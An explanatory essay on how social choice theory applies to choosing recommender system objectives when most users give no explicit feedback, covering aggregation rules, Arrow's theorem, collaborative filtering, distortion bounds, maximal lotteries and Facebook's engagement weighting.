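# Social choice methods for setting recommender system objectives when user feedback is sparse

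## Choosing an objective when most users say nothing

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders the posts, videos, songs, loans or other items each person sees. It orders them by an objective, the quantity its builders have set it to maximize, such as expected watch time or the chance of a click. Each user gets a different feed, but every feed on the platform comes from the same objective, so somebody has to choose one objective for many people who want different things.

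Social choice theory studies how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. The textbook problem starts with a full set of ballots, but platforms rarely have anything like that, because only a small and unrepresentative share of users ever rate an item, answer a survey or change a setting. Whoever sets the objective must therefore assume something about all the other users, even if only that they don't matter.

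### What a recommender system maximises

Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022), in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, describe the design that many large systems share. Moderation removes items that break the platform's rules. A fast filter then cuts the remaining pool, which may run to billions, down to a few hundred or a few thousand candidates. A ranking model gives each candidate a score, and the top scorers fill the feed, often after another pass that adds variety. In simplified form, the score of item *i* for user *u* is

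score(*u*, *i*) = *w*₁ × P(*u* likes *i*) + *w*₂ × P(*u* shares *i*) + … + other signals

Each P is a predicted probability, each *w* is a weight, and the other signals cover such things as the credibility of the source.

The weights on actions such as likes and shares determine much of a recommender's objective. Suppose a user has a 10% chance of liking one post and a 1% chance of sharing it, while the chances for another post are 4% and 3%. With equal weights, the posts score 0.11 and 0.07, so the first ranks higher. If the team decides that a share is worth ten likes, the scores become 0.20 and 0.34 and the order flips, even though the predictions have not changed.

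Teams choose these objectives. Stray and colleagues, several of whom work on such systems, describe a good deal of negotiation within companies. When a change makes a news feed more diverse but lowers some other measure, employees have to debate whether the trade is worth it. Since nobody can observe directly what users value, they argue over proxy metrics, which are easily measured substitutes such as watch time.

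Most proxy metrics come from implicit feedback, which is what users do, such as clicking, watching, sharing or lingering. Explicit feedback is what they say when they rate an item, answer a survey question or use a control. Implicit feedback is more plentiful by many orders of magnitude, and it covers nearly everyone who uses the product. But behaviour has causes other than preference. For example, if older users read more slowly than younger ones, a team that takes reading time as a sign of satisfaction will overestimate how satisfied its older users are. The textbook chapter *Aggregation* describes a smart pantry whose software logs a user eating Doritos whenever they are available, a pattern that habit would explain as well as preference does.

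Engagement and explicit feedback can favour different feeds. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) audited Twitter's engagement-based ranking against a newest-first feed. The ranking amplified hostile posts that users said made them feel worse about their political opponents, and users did not prefer the political tweets it selected. Ranking by stated preferences reduced the angry and partisan material, but Milli and colleagues saw a risk that it would reinforce echo chambers, so explicit feedback is an imperfect guide too, even where a platform has it.

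Explicit feedback is usually sparse, meaning that it covers only a small fraction of the possible user-item pairs. If 50 of a site's 1,000 users each rate 20 of its 10,000 videos, the site has 1,000 ratings for 10 million pairs, or one pair in ten thousand. The other 950 are silent users, who use the system but give little or no explicit feedback. Such a high proportion of silent users is common. According to Stray and colleagues, platforms survey "typically a very small fraction" of their users, and most users don't use the controls because they don't know about them, find them hard to use or see no point in them.

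### Combining preferences

In the usual set-up each person has preferences over a set of outcomes, which here means the possible objectives or the feeds they would produce. An aggregation rule is a procedure that turns many people's preferences into one ranking, score or choice. Four of them recur in work on recommender systems:

- The mean adds up everyone's scores for an option and divides by the number of people.
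- The median is the middle score when all the scores stand in order.
- Majority rule takes two options and picks the one that more than half of the voters prefer.
- The Borda count gives an option one point, from each voter, for every other option that the voter ranks below it. The highest total wins.

The rules can pick different winners from the same ratings. Suppose five users rate two videos from 1 to 5. The first video gets 1, 1, 1, 5 and 5, and the second gets 2 from everyone. The first has the higher mean, 2.6 against 2. The second has the higher median, 2 against 1, and also wins by majority because three of the five users prefer it. Choosing a rule therefore means making a value judgment about whether the enthusiasm of two people should outweigh the mild preference of three.

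Majority rule can also fail to produce a ranking. Suppose three voters rank feeds X, Y and Z in the orders XYZ, YZX and ZXY. Then a majority prefers X to Y, another prefers Y to Z, and another prefers Z to X. Condorcet documented this cycle, and Arrow later proved that no rule for ranking three or more options can meet a short list of modest conditions at once.

A social welfare function, in Arrow's tradition, takes in everyone's rankings and returns a ranking for the group. Stray and colleagues use the term in a sense closer to engineering. Each stakeholder has a utility function, which puts a number on every outcome, and the social welfare function combines the numbers into one. A weighted sum is the simplest version:

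W(*x*) = *a*₁*u*₁(*x*) + *a*₂*u*₂(*x*) + … + *a*ₙ*u*ₙ(*x*)

Here *u*₁(*x*) is the utility of outcome *x* to person 1, *a*₁ is that person's weight, and so on through all *n* people. The designer looks for the recommender policy with the highest expected W. A person's utility may include concern for others, such as a wish that sellers get fair treatment, so maximizing W doesn't have to mean serving only people's self-interest.

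Any system that pools upvotes or watch time across users to rank items for someone else contains an aggregation rule, even if nobody on the team thought of it as voting. The formula doesn't specify where the weights come from, or what value to use for *u* when a person has never expressed a view.

### Before the vote

*Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2020) separates three decisions that designers can't leave to a voting rule. Standing is whose preferences count and with what weight, although Baum discusses the weights under aggregation. Measurement is how to find out what those preferences are, and aggregation is how to combine them. All three decisions have to come first, because a process can't be used to set its own starting conditions. Even when a group votes on who gets to vote, somebody has already decided who takes part in that ballot. For example, women in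 the United States first gained the vote when men voted to give it to them.

Many people without accounts on a platform also have standing. Stray and colleagues mention recommendations that send crowds to a formerly obscure place. The residents there are absent stakeholders, people whom the recommendations affect but who have no way to give feedback on them. Baum suggests that proxies could represent those who cannot speak for themselves, much as a voter who can't attend a meeting gives their vote to a trusted associate.

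To illustrate the problem of measuring people's views, Baum imagines an environmentalist who drives fast. A self-driving car that learned from this person's driving would speed, and one that learned from a questionnaire would save energy. A designer could argue that either car follows the person's real view. Recommender systems have the same gap between implicit and explicit feedback, and such gaps can be enormous. Baum cites a review of 41 studies of how heavily people discount the future, which found estimated rates from −6% to infinity, and attributes much of that spread to the methods of measurement.

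Baum's example for aggregation is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from each exchange with Twitter users. The users who returned most often had the most influence, and Tay learned to write vulgarities that many people did not want. Baum calls this a "vote early and often" principle. Engagement data also give frequent users more influence unless a team corrects for it, since a person who clicks a hundred times a day supplies a hundred times as many data points as a person who clicks once.

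Baum concludes that designers cannot use social choice to avoid making ethical judgements, and that how they make the three decisions can matter more than whether they consult society's views at all. But Baum also grants that social choice may reduce the extent to which designers impose their own views. That still seems a good reason to consult people when the alternative is a product team setting the weights alone.

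Stray and colleagues consider social choice theory foundational but name two difficulties in applying it. One is that preferences are hard to elicit. Formal methods, such as repeatedly asking people which of two options they prefer, demand a lot of participants. Some participants will be uninformed or addicted, some will have lowered their expectations, and some will want something nobody offers. People may also misreport their preferences on purpose once they know that their answers affect the ranking. For example, a video maker has an incentive to claim that their video suits everyone.

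The other difficulty is that every method involves value choices. Somebody has to decide what goes on the ballot, who votes on it, and which rights no vote may override. Stray and colleagues write that "there is more to democracy than voting systems." Sparse feedback combines the two difficulties, because a team without a measurement for most of its users has to fill the gap somehow, and each way of filling it favours some people over others.

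### Two feeds and 1,000 users

A hypothetical platform has 1,000 users, 200 heavy and 800 light, and must choose Feed A or Feed B for all of them. It sends everyone a one-question survey, and 20% of the heavy users and 2% of the light users answer. Among respondents, 75% of the heavy users and 25% of the light users prefer A.

| | Users | Answers | For A | For B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy | 200 | 40 | 30 | 10 |
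| Light | 800 | 16 | 4 | 12 |
| Total | 1,000 | 56 | 34 | 22 |

Counting the answers as they come, A wins by 34 to 22, or about 61%.

An analyst might object that heavy users supplied most of the answers but are only a fifth of the platform. Weighting each group by its true size gives A 75% of the 200 heavy users and 25% of the 800 others, for a total of 350, so B wins with 650.

A product manager might reply that the feed should suit the people who use it most, and that each heavy user spends ten times as many hours on the platform as a light user. Weighting by hours gives A 150 × 10 + 200 = 1,700 and B 50 × 10 + 600 = 1,100, so A wins again with about 61% of the weighted total.

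That figure matches the raw count exactly because heavy users were ten times as likely to answer, which had already given each of them ten times the weight of a light user. A team that just tallies its survey has made the product manager's choice, probably without anyone having proposed it. The analyst and the product manager disagree about how much each user should count, and a different voting rule wouldn't settle that, since majority rule and the Borda count always agree when there are only two options.

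B's 650 to 350 victory also depends on the assumption that silent users resemble the respondents in their own group. If we assume this only for heavy users, A has 150 votes from them and 4 from the light users who answered. To win the head count, A then needs more than 346 of the 784 silent light users, or about 44%.

Only 25% of the light respondents chose A, but the survey cannot rule out 44% support among the other light users. With sixteen answers, a standard 95% confidence interval around 25% would run from about 10% to about 49%, even if the respondents were a random sample. They were not. Suppose that A is the current feed and that people who dislike it are keener to say so. If 2.7% of the light users who prefer B answer, and 1.1% of those who prefer A, the platform receives the same 12 answers for B and 4 for A, even though about 44% of all light users prefer A. Such data are called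 missing not at random, which means that whether a user answers depends on what the answer would have been. The platform could not detect this from the 56 replies alone. Without any assumption about the 944 silent users, the number of users who prefer A could be anywhere from 34 to 978.

Real users divide along similar lines. YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm* (2026) found that 46% of Americans preferred chronological feeds and 26% preferred algorithmic ones. Among the heaviest users, 44% preferred algorithmic feeds and 38% preferred chronological ones. In YouGov's *Time Use* (2026), a survey of 1,122 American adults, 13% reported using social media for 25 hours a week or more, and 32% reported some use but less than five hours. If we take the middle of each band as a rough guide, that 13% would account for about half of all the hours. Weighting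 preferences by hours would therefore shift the national result strongly toward algorithmic feeds, but might not reverse it, because the lead among heavy users is narrow.

The reason heavy users prefer algorithmic feeds is less clear. In January 2025 YouGov found that adults under 30 preferred algorithmic feeds by 51% to 30%, while Americans overall preferred chronological ones by 51% to 24%. It also found that 43% of the under-30s spent at least five hours a day on social media, against 13% of older adults, so age may explain part of the pattern. In Sky TG24's *Feed social* (2026), an Italian report on a recent YouGov survey, Gianluca De Feo also links the preference to age, and reads the figures as a sign that the most frequent users adapt to the algorithm and learn to like it. If so, a platform that weights users by hours is giving extra weight to a preference that its own feed helped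 to create. But it could equally be that people who like the feed stay longer, and these polls can't distinguish between the explanations.

The form of the question also matters. In March 2023 YouGov asked Americans to rate each kind of feed rather than choose between them. 76% said chronological order was a good idea and 48% said the same of algorithmic order, so at least 24% approved of both. A platform that asked only about its algorithmic feed could report that nearly half the public was in favour.

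### Ways to treat a silent user

A designer who has to act on sparse feedback has roughly seven options, each based on a different guess about the 944 people in the example.

| Treatment | Assumption about silent users | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | They don't count, or they split as the respondents did | A wins, 34 to 22 |
| Weight up similar respondents | They resemble respondents in their own group | B wins, 650 to 350 |
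| Predict their answers | Their behaviour indicates what they would have said | Depends on the model |
| Assume a neutral value | They are indifferent | A wins, 506 to 494 |
| Apply a default | They accept what they don't change | 966 users get B if B is the default, 978 get A if A is |
| Ask a random sample | The people drawn by lot resemble the rest | With 100 full replies, a margin of error of about nine points |
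| Appoint a representative | Somebody else can speak for them | Depends on the representative and the votes they carry |

Weighting up often means inverse propensity weighting, which counts each answer in inverse proportion to the estimated chance of receiving it, so that one heavy respondent stands for five users and one light respondent for fifty. Prediction, or imputation, fills in each missing answer. Stray and colleagues report that companies commonly train a model on users who answered a survey, then use it to estimate from behaviour what everyone else would have said. They add that these estimates are still proxies and need constant checking against real answers. Such a model can divide users more finely than into heavy and light, but it learns only from people who replied, so it also relies on the assumption that silent users resemble respondents who behave as they do.

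Using a neutral value for silent users can affect the decision. A stays ahead, but its share falls from 61% to 50.6%. If the platform required 55% before changing anything, it would keep the present feed, whichever that was.

Defaults differ from the other treatments because each person can end up with a different feed. They also have the most influence, since whoever sets the default in the example chooses for more than nine users in ten. Someone other than the company can set it. *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports on a move by Australia's government to switch feeds to chronological defaults. The country's parliament passed online safety laws in November that included an algorithm feature, according to *Should social media algorithms be opt-in?* (Channel 4 News, 2026). Teach Us Consent, which had campaigned there for recommendations to be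 opt-in, is now campaigning for the same rule in Britain. Under an opt-in rule, users who say nothing get no recommendation feed.

Random sampling works only if the people drawn reply. At the response rates in the example, inviting 100 users by lot would bring in five or six answers, mostly from heavy users, so the result would still be biased towards them. The organisers have to pay people or keep contacting them until nearly everyone has taken part. Even then, a sample of users would include none of the residents of that formerly obscure place, because they have no accounts. The platform therefore has no behaviour from which to predict their preferences and no feed on which to set a default. Unless the platform asks them directly, the designer has to decide who speaks for them and how many votes that representative gets.

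## Collaborative filtering as a voting system

Collaborative filtering predicts what one user would think of an item from what other users thought of it. A typical early system weighted each other user by how closely their past ratings matched those of the active user, the person waiting for a recommendation. It then predicted each of the active user's missing ratings from a weighted average of the other users' ratings.

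In effect, the other users vote on what the active user will see, and the weighted average is the aggregation rule. Pennock, Horvitz and Giles (2000) started from Arrow's theorem in *Social Choice Theory and Recommender Systems* and asked which rules of this kind could satisfy the conditions that voting theorists set for elections.

### Arrow's theorem

The theorem concerns rules that turn everyone's rankings into one group ranking, which may contain ties but not cycles. With at least three options and two voters, no rule meets all of these conditions:

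- Universal domain: the rule gives a result for every possible set of rankings.
- Unanimity: if every voter ranks X above Y, so does the group.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the group's order of X and Y depends only on how each voter orders X and Y.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no single voter whose strict preferences the group always adopts.

The Borda count violates independence. Suppose three voters rank three films XYZ and two rank them YZX. Y wins with 7 points to X's 6. If the two voters now move Z to last place, X wins with 8 points to Y's 7, although no voter has changed their ranking of X relative to Y. Majority votes on each pair satisfy independence, but they can produce a cycle.

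### Copying one neighbour

Pennock and colleagues arrange the ratings in a table with a row for each user and a column for each title. Most cells can be blank, and a collaborative filter fills in the blanks in the active user's row. Three of Arrow's conditions carry over almost unchanged. The filter must work on any table and give a prediction for every title that somebody has rated. If all the other users rate J above K, it must predict that the active user will too. Its ranking of two unseen titles may depend only on the ratings of those two and of titles the active user has already rated, since the latter show which users are similar.

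The fourth condition, scale invariance, reflects a view common among economists that one person's scale cannot be compared with another's. Multiplying all of a user's ratings by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, must not change the recommended order. Ranking by plain averages violates this condition. Suppose one critic gives film J four stars out of five and film K three, while another gives J 60 out of 100 and K 70. The raw averages are 32 for J and 36.5 for K, but if we convert the stars to a 100-point scale, they become 70 and 65, and J ranks above K.

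Pennock and colleagues found that when the active user has at least three unseen titles, the only method that meets all four conditions is to pick one other user and copy that user's ranking. If this neighbour hasn't rated some of the titles, a second neighbour ranks those, and a third ranks any that are still unrated. Pennock and colleagues call this a "cascade of dictators".

A dictator is less of a concern here than in an election because each active user can have a different one, chosen for similar taste. However, the method discards nearly all the data. Sparse feedback makes this worse because the best neighbour will have rated only a few of the unseen titles, so much of the list will come from people further down the cascade.

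Putting everyone on a common scale, with 0 for a user's lowest rating and 1 for their highest, can break independence. A critic's highest rating may belong to some third film, and a change to that rating could then reorder J and K. A system could avoid this by taking each critic's range only from films that the active user has already rated. This seems to satisfy the conditions as Pennock and colleagues word them, but their proof needs a stricter form of scale invariance, in which stretching only a critic's ratings of the unseen films must make no difference. The method would help little on a sparse table anyway, because most pairs of users have few rated films in common, and a range taken from one or two films is mostly noise.

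Practical systems usually give up scale invariance. GroupLens and Ringo, two pioneering 1990s recommenders, meet a weaker condition called translation invariance, under which a designer may add a different constant to each user's ratings but must multiply everyone's by the same number. This condition allows for users who rate everything generously, but it assumes that the gap between a 6 and an 8 means the same to everybody. When translation invariance replaces scale invariance, the only possible method is a weighted average with no negative weights. Pennock and colleagues could therefore formally justify a formula that designers already used.

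Systems that use correlations as weights meet fewer of the conditions. They give a neighbour with opposite tastes a negative weight, so they can rank J below K even when every other user prefers J. Pennock and colleagues also describe a two-stage method that keeps scale invariance. The first stage meets all four conditions but can produce cycles, and when the second stage removes them, irrelevant titles can affect the order.

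None of these results determines the weights. In the usual formula, a user who has never rated anything has no measurable similarity to anyone, and so has no influence on anyone's recommendations.

### Users who have rated a few items

A weighted average fills in each missing rating with a single number. In *Tailored recommendations*, Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2020) instead represent a user by the set of all utility functions that fit the ratings the user has given. The user prefers one item to another only if every function in the set agrees. A user who has rated two films out of five therefore has a definite preference between those two, but usually not about the rest.

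They then impose two principles. Under Acceptance, the recommendation must respect every preference the active user has expressed. Under Pareto, if all the other users prefer one item to another, the recommendation must too. They illustrate these principles with ratings out of 10 like the following:

| | P | Q | R | S | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active user | 3 | 4 | – | – | – |
| Neighbour 1 | 5 | 2 | 10 | – | 8 |
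| Neighbour 2 | 1 | 6 | 2 | 9 | – |

A standard correlation-based filter predicts 0.375 for film R and ranks it last, below P, although both neighbours rated R above P. This happens because the users have rated so few films in common. A correlation computed from two films can only be +1 or −1, unless one of the users rated them equally. Neighbour 1 preferred P to Q and the active user preferred Q to P, so their correlation is −1, and Neighbour 1's rating of 10 for R sharply lowers the prediction for R.

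Danan and colleagues proved that recommendations satisfy both principles if and only if they are based on what they call virtual guides. A virtual guide is an imaginary user who agrees with everything the active user has said, and whose ratings are a weighted sum of ratings the other users might give, with nonnegative weights and possibly an added constant. Many guides fit the table above. All of them place R above P, and S above Q above P, but they disagree about the other six of the ten pairs of films. A designer who keeps all the guides can therefore order only four pairs. Choosing a single guide gives a complete list, but one guide puts S at the top and another puts T there.

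More ratings narrow the choice of guides. If the active user gives R a 6, Neighbour 1 gives S a 5 and Neighbour 2 gives T a 1, the only guide left is the plain average of the two neighbours, which recommends S first. The correlation-based filter recommends T first, ahead of R, even though both neighbours prefer R to T. This would not violate unanimity as Pennock and colleagues define it, because their version covers only pairs in which the active user has seen neither film. Danan and colleagues apply unanimity to every pair, and much of their case against existing filters depends on that difference.

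Another question is whether recommendations can stay stable as ratings come in. If a new rating from the active user is allowed to add to the earlier order but never reverse it, the designer has to keep all the guides. With three or more items, no rule that always gives a complete list can stay stable in this way as other users add ratings, so a platform that has to fill a feed must accept some reversals. There may be no guide at all if the active user strongly prefers one option to another and everyone else leans the other way.

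The stable rule works poorly when even one other user has rated nothing. That user could have any tastes, including exactly those of the active user, so every way of completing the active user's ratings qualifies as a guide. The rule then recommends nothing beyond what the active user has already stated. To avoid this, a designer would have to exclude users who have rated nothing or guess their preferences.

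The number of users who share the same ratings doesn't affect the rule's results either, since a thousand such users generate the same guides as one. Danan and colleagues point out that this protects the rule against someone who floods a site with copies of a fake account. It also means that a large majority has no more influence than a lone dissenter. They call the stable rule "arguably quite extreme", and they used small examples rather than data from a platform.

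### What a ranking leaves out

Even a complete ranking contains no information about how strongly people feel. Procaccia and Rosenschein introduced distortion in 2006 to measure how much harm this can do. Let the welfare of an option be the sum of everyone's utility for it. Then

distortion = the largest possible value of (welfare of the best option ÷ welfare of the chosen option)

where the maximum covers every set of votes and every set of utilities that could have produced those votes. If the rule chooses by lottery, its expected welfare goes in the denominator.

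Suppose 100 users vote on objectives A and B. Both objectives are worth 0.5 to 51 of the users, who break the tie in favour of A. For the other 49, A is worth 0 and B is worth 1.

| | Users | Utility of A | Utility of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly indifferent | 51 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Want only B | 49 | 0 | 1 |
| Total welfare | 100 | 25.5 | 74.5 |

The majority picks A, but B would have produced 2.9 times as much welfare. With more voters and a narrower majority, the ratio approaches 3, the worst case for two options when each voter's utilities add up to 1.

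Most of this research assumes that each person's utilities add up to 1. Boutilier, Caragiannis and colleagues (2012) explain in *Optimal Social Choice Functions* that this gives people equal "weights", since otherwise a person with larger numbers would have more say over which outcome counts as best. On a platform, someone who visits once a month therefore has the same total utility to distribute as someone who visits every hour. The product manager who wanted to weight users by the hours they spend on the platform would reject this assumption.

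Choosing the winner by lottery reduces the worst case. One rule gives an option 0.843 points for each first place and 0.157 for each second place, then draws the winner with probability proportional to points. In the example, A would have a 50.7% chance of winning, expected welfare would be 49.7, and the ratio would fall to 1.5. A platform could show each feed for a corresponding share of the time instead of relying on a single draw.

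Among rules that always pick one winner, the best achievable distortion grows with the square of *m*, the number of options. Boutilier and colleagues proved that with lotteries it must grow at least as fast as √*m*. Their argument can be illustrated with 100 options and 1,000 users, divided into ten groups of 100 that each have a different favourite. Any lottery gives at least one of the ten favourites a chance of 10% or less. The group behind that favourite could care about nothing else, while everyone outside the group is indifferent between all 100 options. The favourite would then have a total welfare of 109, and every other option would have 9. The lottery's expected welfare would be at most 19, so the best option would be at least 5.7 times as good.

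Boutilier and colleagues also found a lottery rule that comes close to this limit. Its distortion grows as √*m* times a factor that is at most five for any catalogue a platform could hold. Ebadian, Kahng and colleagues (2022) removed the extra factor in *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting*. Their rule uses small representative sets of options, chosen so that as many users as possible rank at least one highly. Representation helps total welfare because the worst losses come from ignoring a large group that cares a great deal when other users care little.

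Product teams usually choose between a few objectives, and growth rates are of little use for that. In *Computational Aspects of Distortion*, Ebadian, Latifian and colleagues (2026) calculated distortion for up to five options. They covered scoring rules, which award points by position, as the Borda count does.

| Options | Best scoring rule, one winner | Best scoring rule, lottery | Lower limit for any lottery |
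|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 5.5 | 1.87 | 1.84 |
| 4 | 8.33 | 2.19 | 2.09 |
| 5 | 11.42 | 2.47 | 2.30 |

These are worst cases, and Boutilier and colleagues call the worst-case model the least practical of the three they study. If each user's utility for each option is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, no rule has higher expected welfare than the Borda count. In their third model, the designer knows the utilities of a sample of users and fits a scoring rule to them. In tests on simulated preferences and a real data set, both the fitted rules and the Borda count lost very little welfare on average.

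Asking voters a few numerical questions also helps. Ebadian and colleagues cite a 2021 result by Amanatidis and others, who kept distortion below a fixed constant by adding a modest number of these questions to the rankings. This is encouraging for platforms that can get people to answer, but it requires more feedback from voters who have already ranked every option.

### Maximal lotteries

Arrow's theorem applies to rules that produce a ranking. A rule that produces a lottery, meaning a set of probabilities over the options, can handle majority cycles differently. In a cycle there is no Condorcet winner, which is an option that beats every other in a head-to-head majority vote, but there is always a maximal lottery, which no option or other lottery beats on average.

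Suppose 35 users rank three feeds in the order XYZ, 40 rank them YZX and 25 rank them ZXY. X beats Y by 60 to 40, Y beats Z by 75 to 25, and Z beats X by 65 to 35. The maximal lottery gives X a 50% chance, Y 30% and Z 20%. Against a challenger that always offers X, the lottery loses by 20 votes when it draws Y and wins by 30 when it draws Z. Since 0.3 × 20 equals 0.2 × 30, the lottery ties on average, as it does against Y and against Z. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes this as a two-player game in which each player names an option and the payoff is the majority margin. A maximal lottery is the strategy with the best guaranteed result.

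If there is a Condorcet winner, the lottery picks it with certainty. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015) cites strong evidence that political elections usually have one, so the lottery may seldom need to randomize. But in the example with 100 users, A is the Condorcet winner, so a maximal lottery always chooses it and the loss is still a factor of 2.9.

The result changes if people's choices are noisy. Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, studies language models trained on pairwise comparisons, and assumes that people pick the better option more reliably when the difference matters more to them. Under that assumption, the 51 nearly indifferent users would split about evenly, and B would win. Yang uses a number β to measure how reliable people's choices are. When β is large, a training method based on the same game as maximal lotteries has a distortion of about β/2, the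 best that any method can achieve. Methods that fit a single score to each response have a distortion of at least about β. The guarantee weakens as people become more consistent, presumably because a consistent answer doesn't show how much the person cares.

Calculating a maximal lottery directly requires the majority margin for every pair of options. In *A Natural Adaptive Process for Collective Decision-Making*, Brandl and Brandt (2021) approximate one without collecting those margins. Their procedure uses an urn of balls, each labelled with an option. In each round, a randomly chosen voter compares the options on two balls drawn from the urn, and the preferred option is the decision for that round. The losing ball is relabelled to match the winner, and both go back in the urn. Occasionally, a random ball gets a random label, so that no option disappears for good. Brandl and Brandt proved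 that, over many rounds, the share of decisions going to each option comes close to a maximal lottery. In the example above, X would win about half the rounds.

A recommender has to serve different users differently, but it can't keep a separate urn for each of them. *Adaptive Preference Aggregation for Recommender Systems* (Heymann, 2025) replaces the urns with a neural network. The network takes in a description of a user, such as past behaviour or demographic data, and outputs the number of balls for each option in that user's urn. At each step, the system samples a user, draws two options in proportion to the balls, and asks which the user prefers. Training then moves the network's output towards an urn with one more ball for the winner and one fewer for the loser. Users with the same description share an urn, so each of them gets the maximal lottery for that group.

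Heymann presents this as an alternative to Bayesian Personalized Ranking, a popular method that gives each item a score for each type of user. Scores can't represent a preference cycle, because X would need a higher score than Y, Y than Z, and Z than X. Bayesian Personalized Ranking also assumes that a user prefers an item they clicked to one they didn't, so it counts a missing click as a vote against the item. Heymann's method avoids that assumption by using explicit choices, but platforms have much less of this kind of feedback.

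The experiments used simulated voters. In the workshop paper, Heymann placed voters and options in a three-dimensional space and had each voter prefer the nearer option. The network's only information about a voter was which of two groups the voter belonged to. Heymann arranged one group's preferences so that a score-based method would not choose the option the majority preferred. After training, the network's output matched the theoretical maximal lottery for both groups. A longer version, *Adaptive Preference Aggregation* (2025), uses a rock-paper-scissors arrangement to illustrate the cycles, and Heymann compared the network's output there with exactly calculated lotteries.

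These tests show that a small network can learn the right lottery when simulated voters answer every question. Heymann says that the next step is a large-scale trial, and that the method may need more answers than it should. The method also makes little use of the main idea behind collaborative filtering, that a person's opinion of one thing helps predict their opinion of another. A designer working with sparse feedback would most want to keep that idea.

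### Who supplies the preferences

Arrow's theorem and the distortion bounds assume that every voter ranks every option. (A separate impossibility result, discussed with the video-scoring project Tournesol, deals with sparse scores directly.) Pennock and colleagues allow missing ratings but don't model why they are missing, and Danan and colleagues assume the ratings they have are truthful. On real platforms, ratings are often missing not at random, and why they are missing can matter more than how many are missing.

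Ghodsi, Latifian and Seddighin (2018), in *On the Distortion Value of Elections with Abstention*, studied a case in which abstention improves the worst-case result. Two candidates and all the voters have positions on a line, and the best winner is the candidate with the smallest total distance to the voters. When everybody votes, the winner's total distance can be up to three times the minimum. The researchers then let people abstain, with each voter's chance of voting equal to the difference between their distances to the two candidates divided by the sum of those distances. The worst-case ratio for the candidate with the most expected votes falls to 1.522, because the people who abstain are mainly those near the midpoint between the candidates, who have little at stake.

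The example with 100 users works the same way. If the 51 nearly indifferent users ignore the survey, B wins by 49 to 0 and welfare is as high as it can be. If the 49 who want only B ignore it instead, perhaps because they have given up on the platform, A wins by 51 to 0 and the platform has no sign that anyone objected.

The urn process assumes that every voter is equally likely to be drawn and always answers. Suppose a platform ran it on the 1,000 heavy and light users from the earlier survey, with the same response rates, and drew again whenever a user didn't reply. About 94% of its requests would go unanswered, and the urn would fill with Feed A, the winner of the raw count, even if most users prefer Feed B.

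## Facebook and Twitter: inferring what users value from what they do

Most platforms rank posts by users' predicted actions instead of asking users what they value, which avoids the problem of unanswered questions. A model can predict likes and comments for every user, even one who has never left either. However, the model learns from users who did act, and the company still has to decide how much weight to give each type of action.

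### Facebook's points

In late 2017 people were liking, commenting on and resharing Facebook posts less than before. According to internal documents seen by CNN's Rachel Metz, the company quickly settled on a new ranking metric, "meaningful social interactions", and launched it in early 2018. In *Facebook Recently Announced a Major Update to News Feed; Here’s What’s Changing*, Mosseri (2018) said the aim was a feed that was more about connecting with people and less about "consuming media in isolation".

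*What the Facebook Papers Taught Us About Affect and Design* quotes the Wall Street Journal's account of the points each action earned:

| Action | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, reshare without text, reply to an invitation | 5 |
| Significant comment, message, reshare or RSVP | 30 |

Other multipliers depended on how the people involved knew each other. In *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, Merrill and Oremus (2021) reported that Facebook recalculates every post's score each time a user refreshes the feed. The company has said it can use more than 10,000 signals to predict what the user will do.

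Suppose that of every 1,000 people who see a family photo, 100 like it. Of every 1,000 who see a provocative article, three react with an angry face and three write a long comment objecting to it. The photo earns 100 points and the article earns 105, so on average the article ranks higher. The six people who objected count for more than the 100 who were pleased, and the 994 who saw the article and did nothing add no points.

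The weights reflected what Facebook wanted as well as its guesses about users. Merrill and Oremus describe a pattern of very high weights on new features that the company hoped people would adopt, with the weight on live video going as high as 600. Facebook had also found that people posted more when friends interacted with their posts, so a weight of 30 on comments favoured people who write comments partly because their comments kept others writing.

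*Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) describes an email that Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of BuzzFeed, sent to Facebook in the fall of 2018. A BuzzFeed list about things white people say had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people criticizing BuzzFeed or arguing about race. BuzzFeed's news videos and its articles on animals and self-care had trouble reaching users. If all 16,000 comments counted as significant, they were worth 480,000 likes, at 30 likes each, regardless of what the commenters thought of the list.

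Facebook's researchers found that publishers and political parties were shifting their posts towards outrage. They also concluded that "misinformation, toxicity, and violent content are inordinately prevalent among reshares", according to a Journal report quoted in Political Wire's *Memos Show How Facebook Rewarded Outrage and Toxicity* (2021). Facebook spokesman Andy Stone replied that ranking changes were not to blame for divisions that had been growing for decades, according to the News Media Alliance, a publishers' lobby. He may well be right about the divisions, but the finding about reshares doesn't depend on what caused them.

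### What an angry reaction was worth

Facebook changed the weight on emoji reactions several times. Merrill and Oremus give these values, in likes:

| | Angry | Love and sad |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 5 | 5 |
| 2018 | 4 | 4 |
| 2020, first change | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| September 2020 | 0 | 2 |

The original reasoning was that choosing an emoji takes an extra step, so it signals a stronger response than a like. But a strong response can be negative. Mark Zuckerberg suggested in a public reply that people use the angry face to show dislike, although doing so would bring them more of what they disliked.

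According to a 2020 document, Facebook users clicked the angry face 429 million times a week and "like" 63 billion times. Even at five points each, the angry clicks would have produced only about 3% as many points as the likes. The weight mattered mostly for the small set of posts that made people angry. In 2019, Facebook's data scientists found that angry reactions were much more frequent on misinformation, toxic posts and low-quality news.

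Staff proposed cutting the anger reaction's weight that year. The proposal depended on executives being "comfortable with the principle of different values for different reaction types", and at the last minute the company decided against applying it worldwide. One employee later wrote that "the voice of caution" had won. Calling this caution is odd, because giving anger the same weight as love is also a judgment about what anger means. Employees disagreed about that meaning. One called anger a "core human emotion", and another pointed out that posts that anger people might be essential to protest movements against corrupt regimes.

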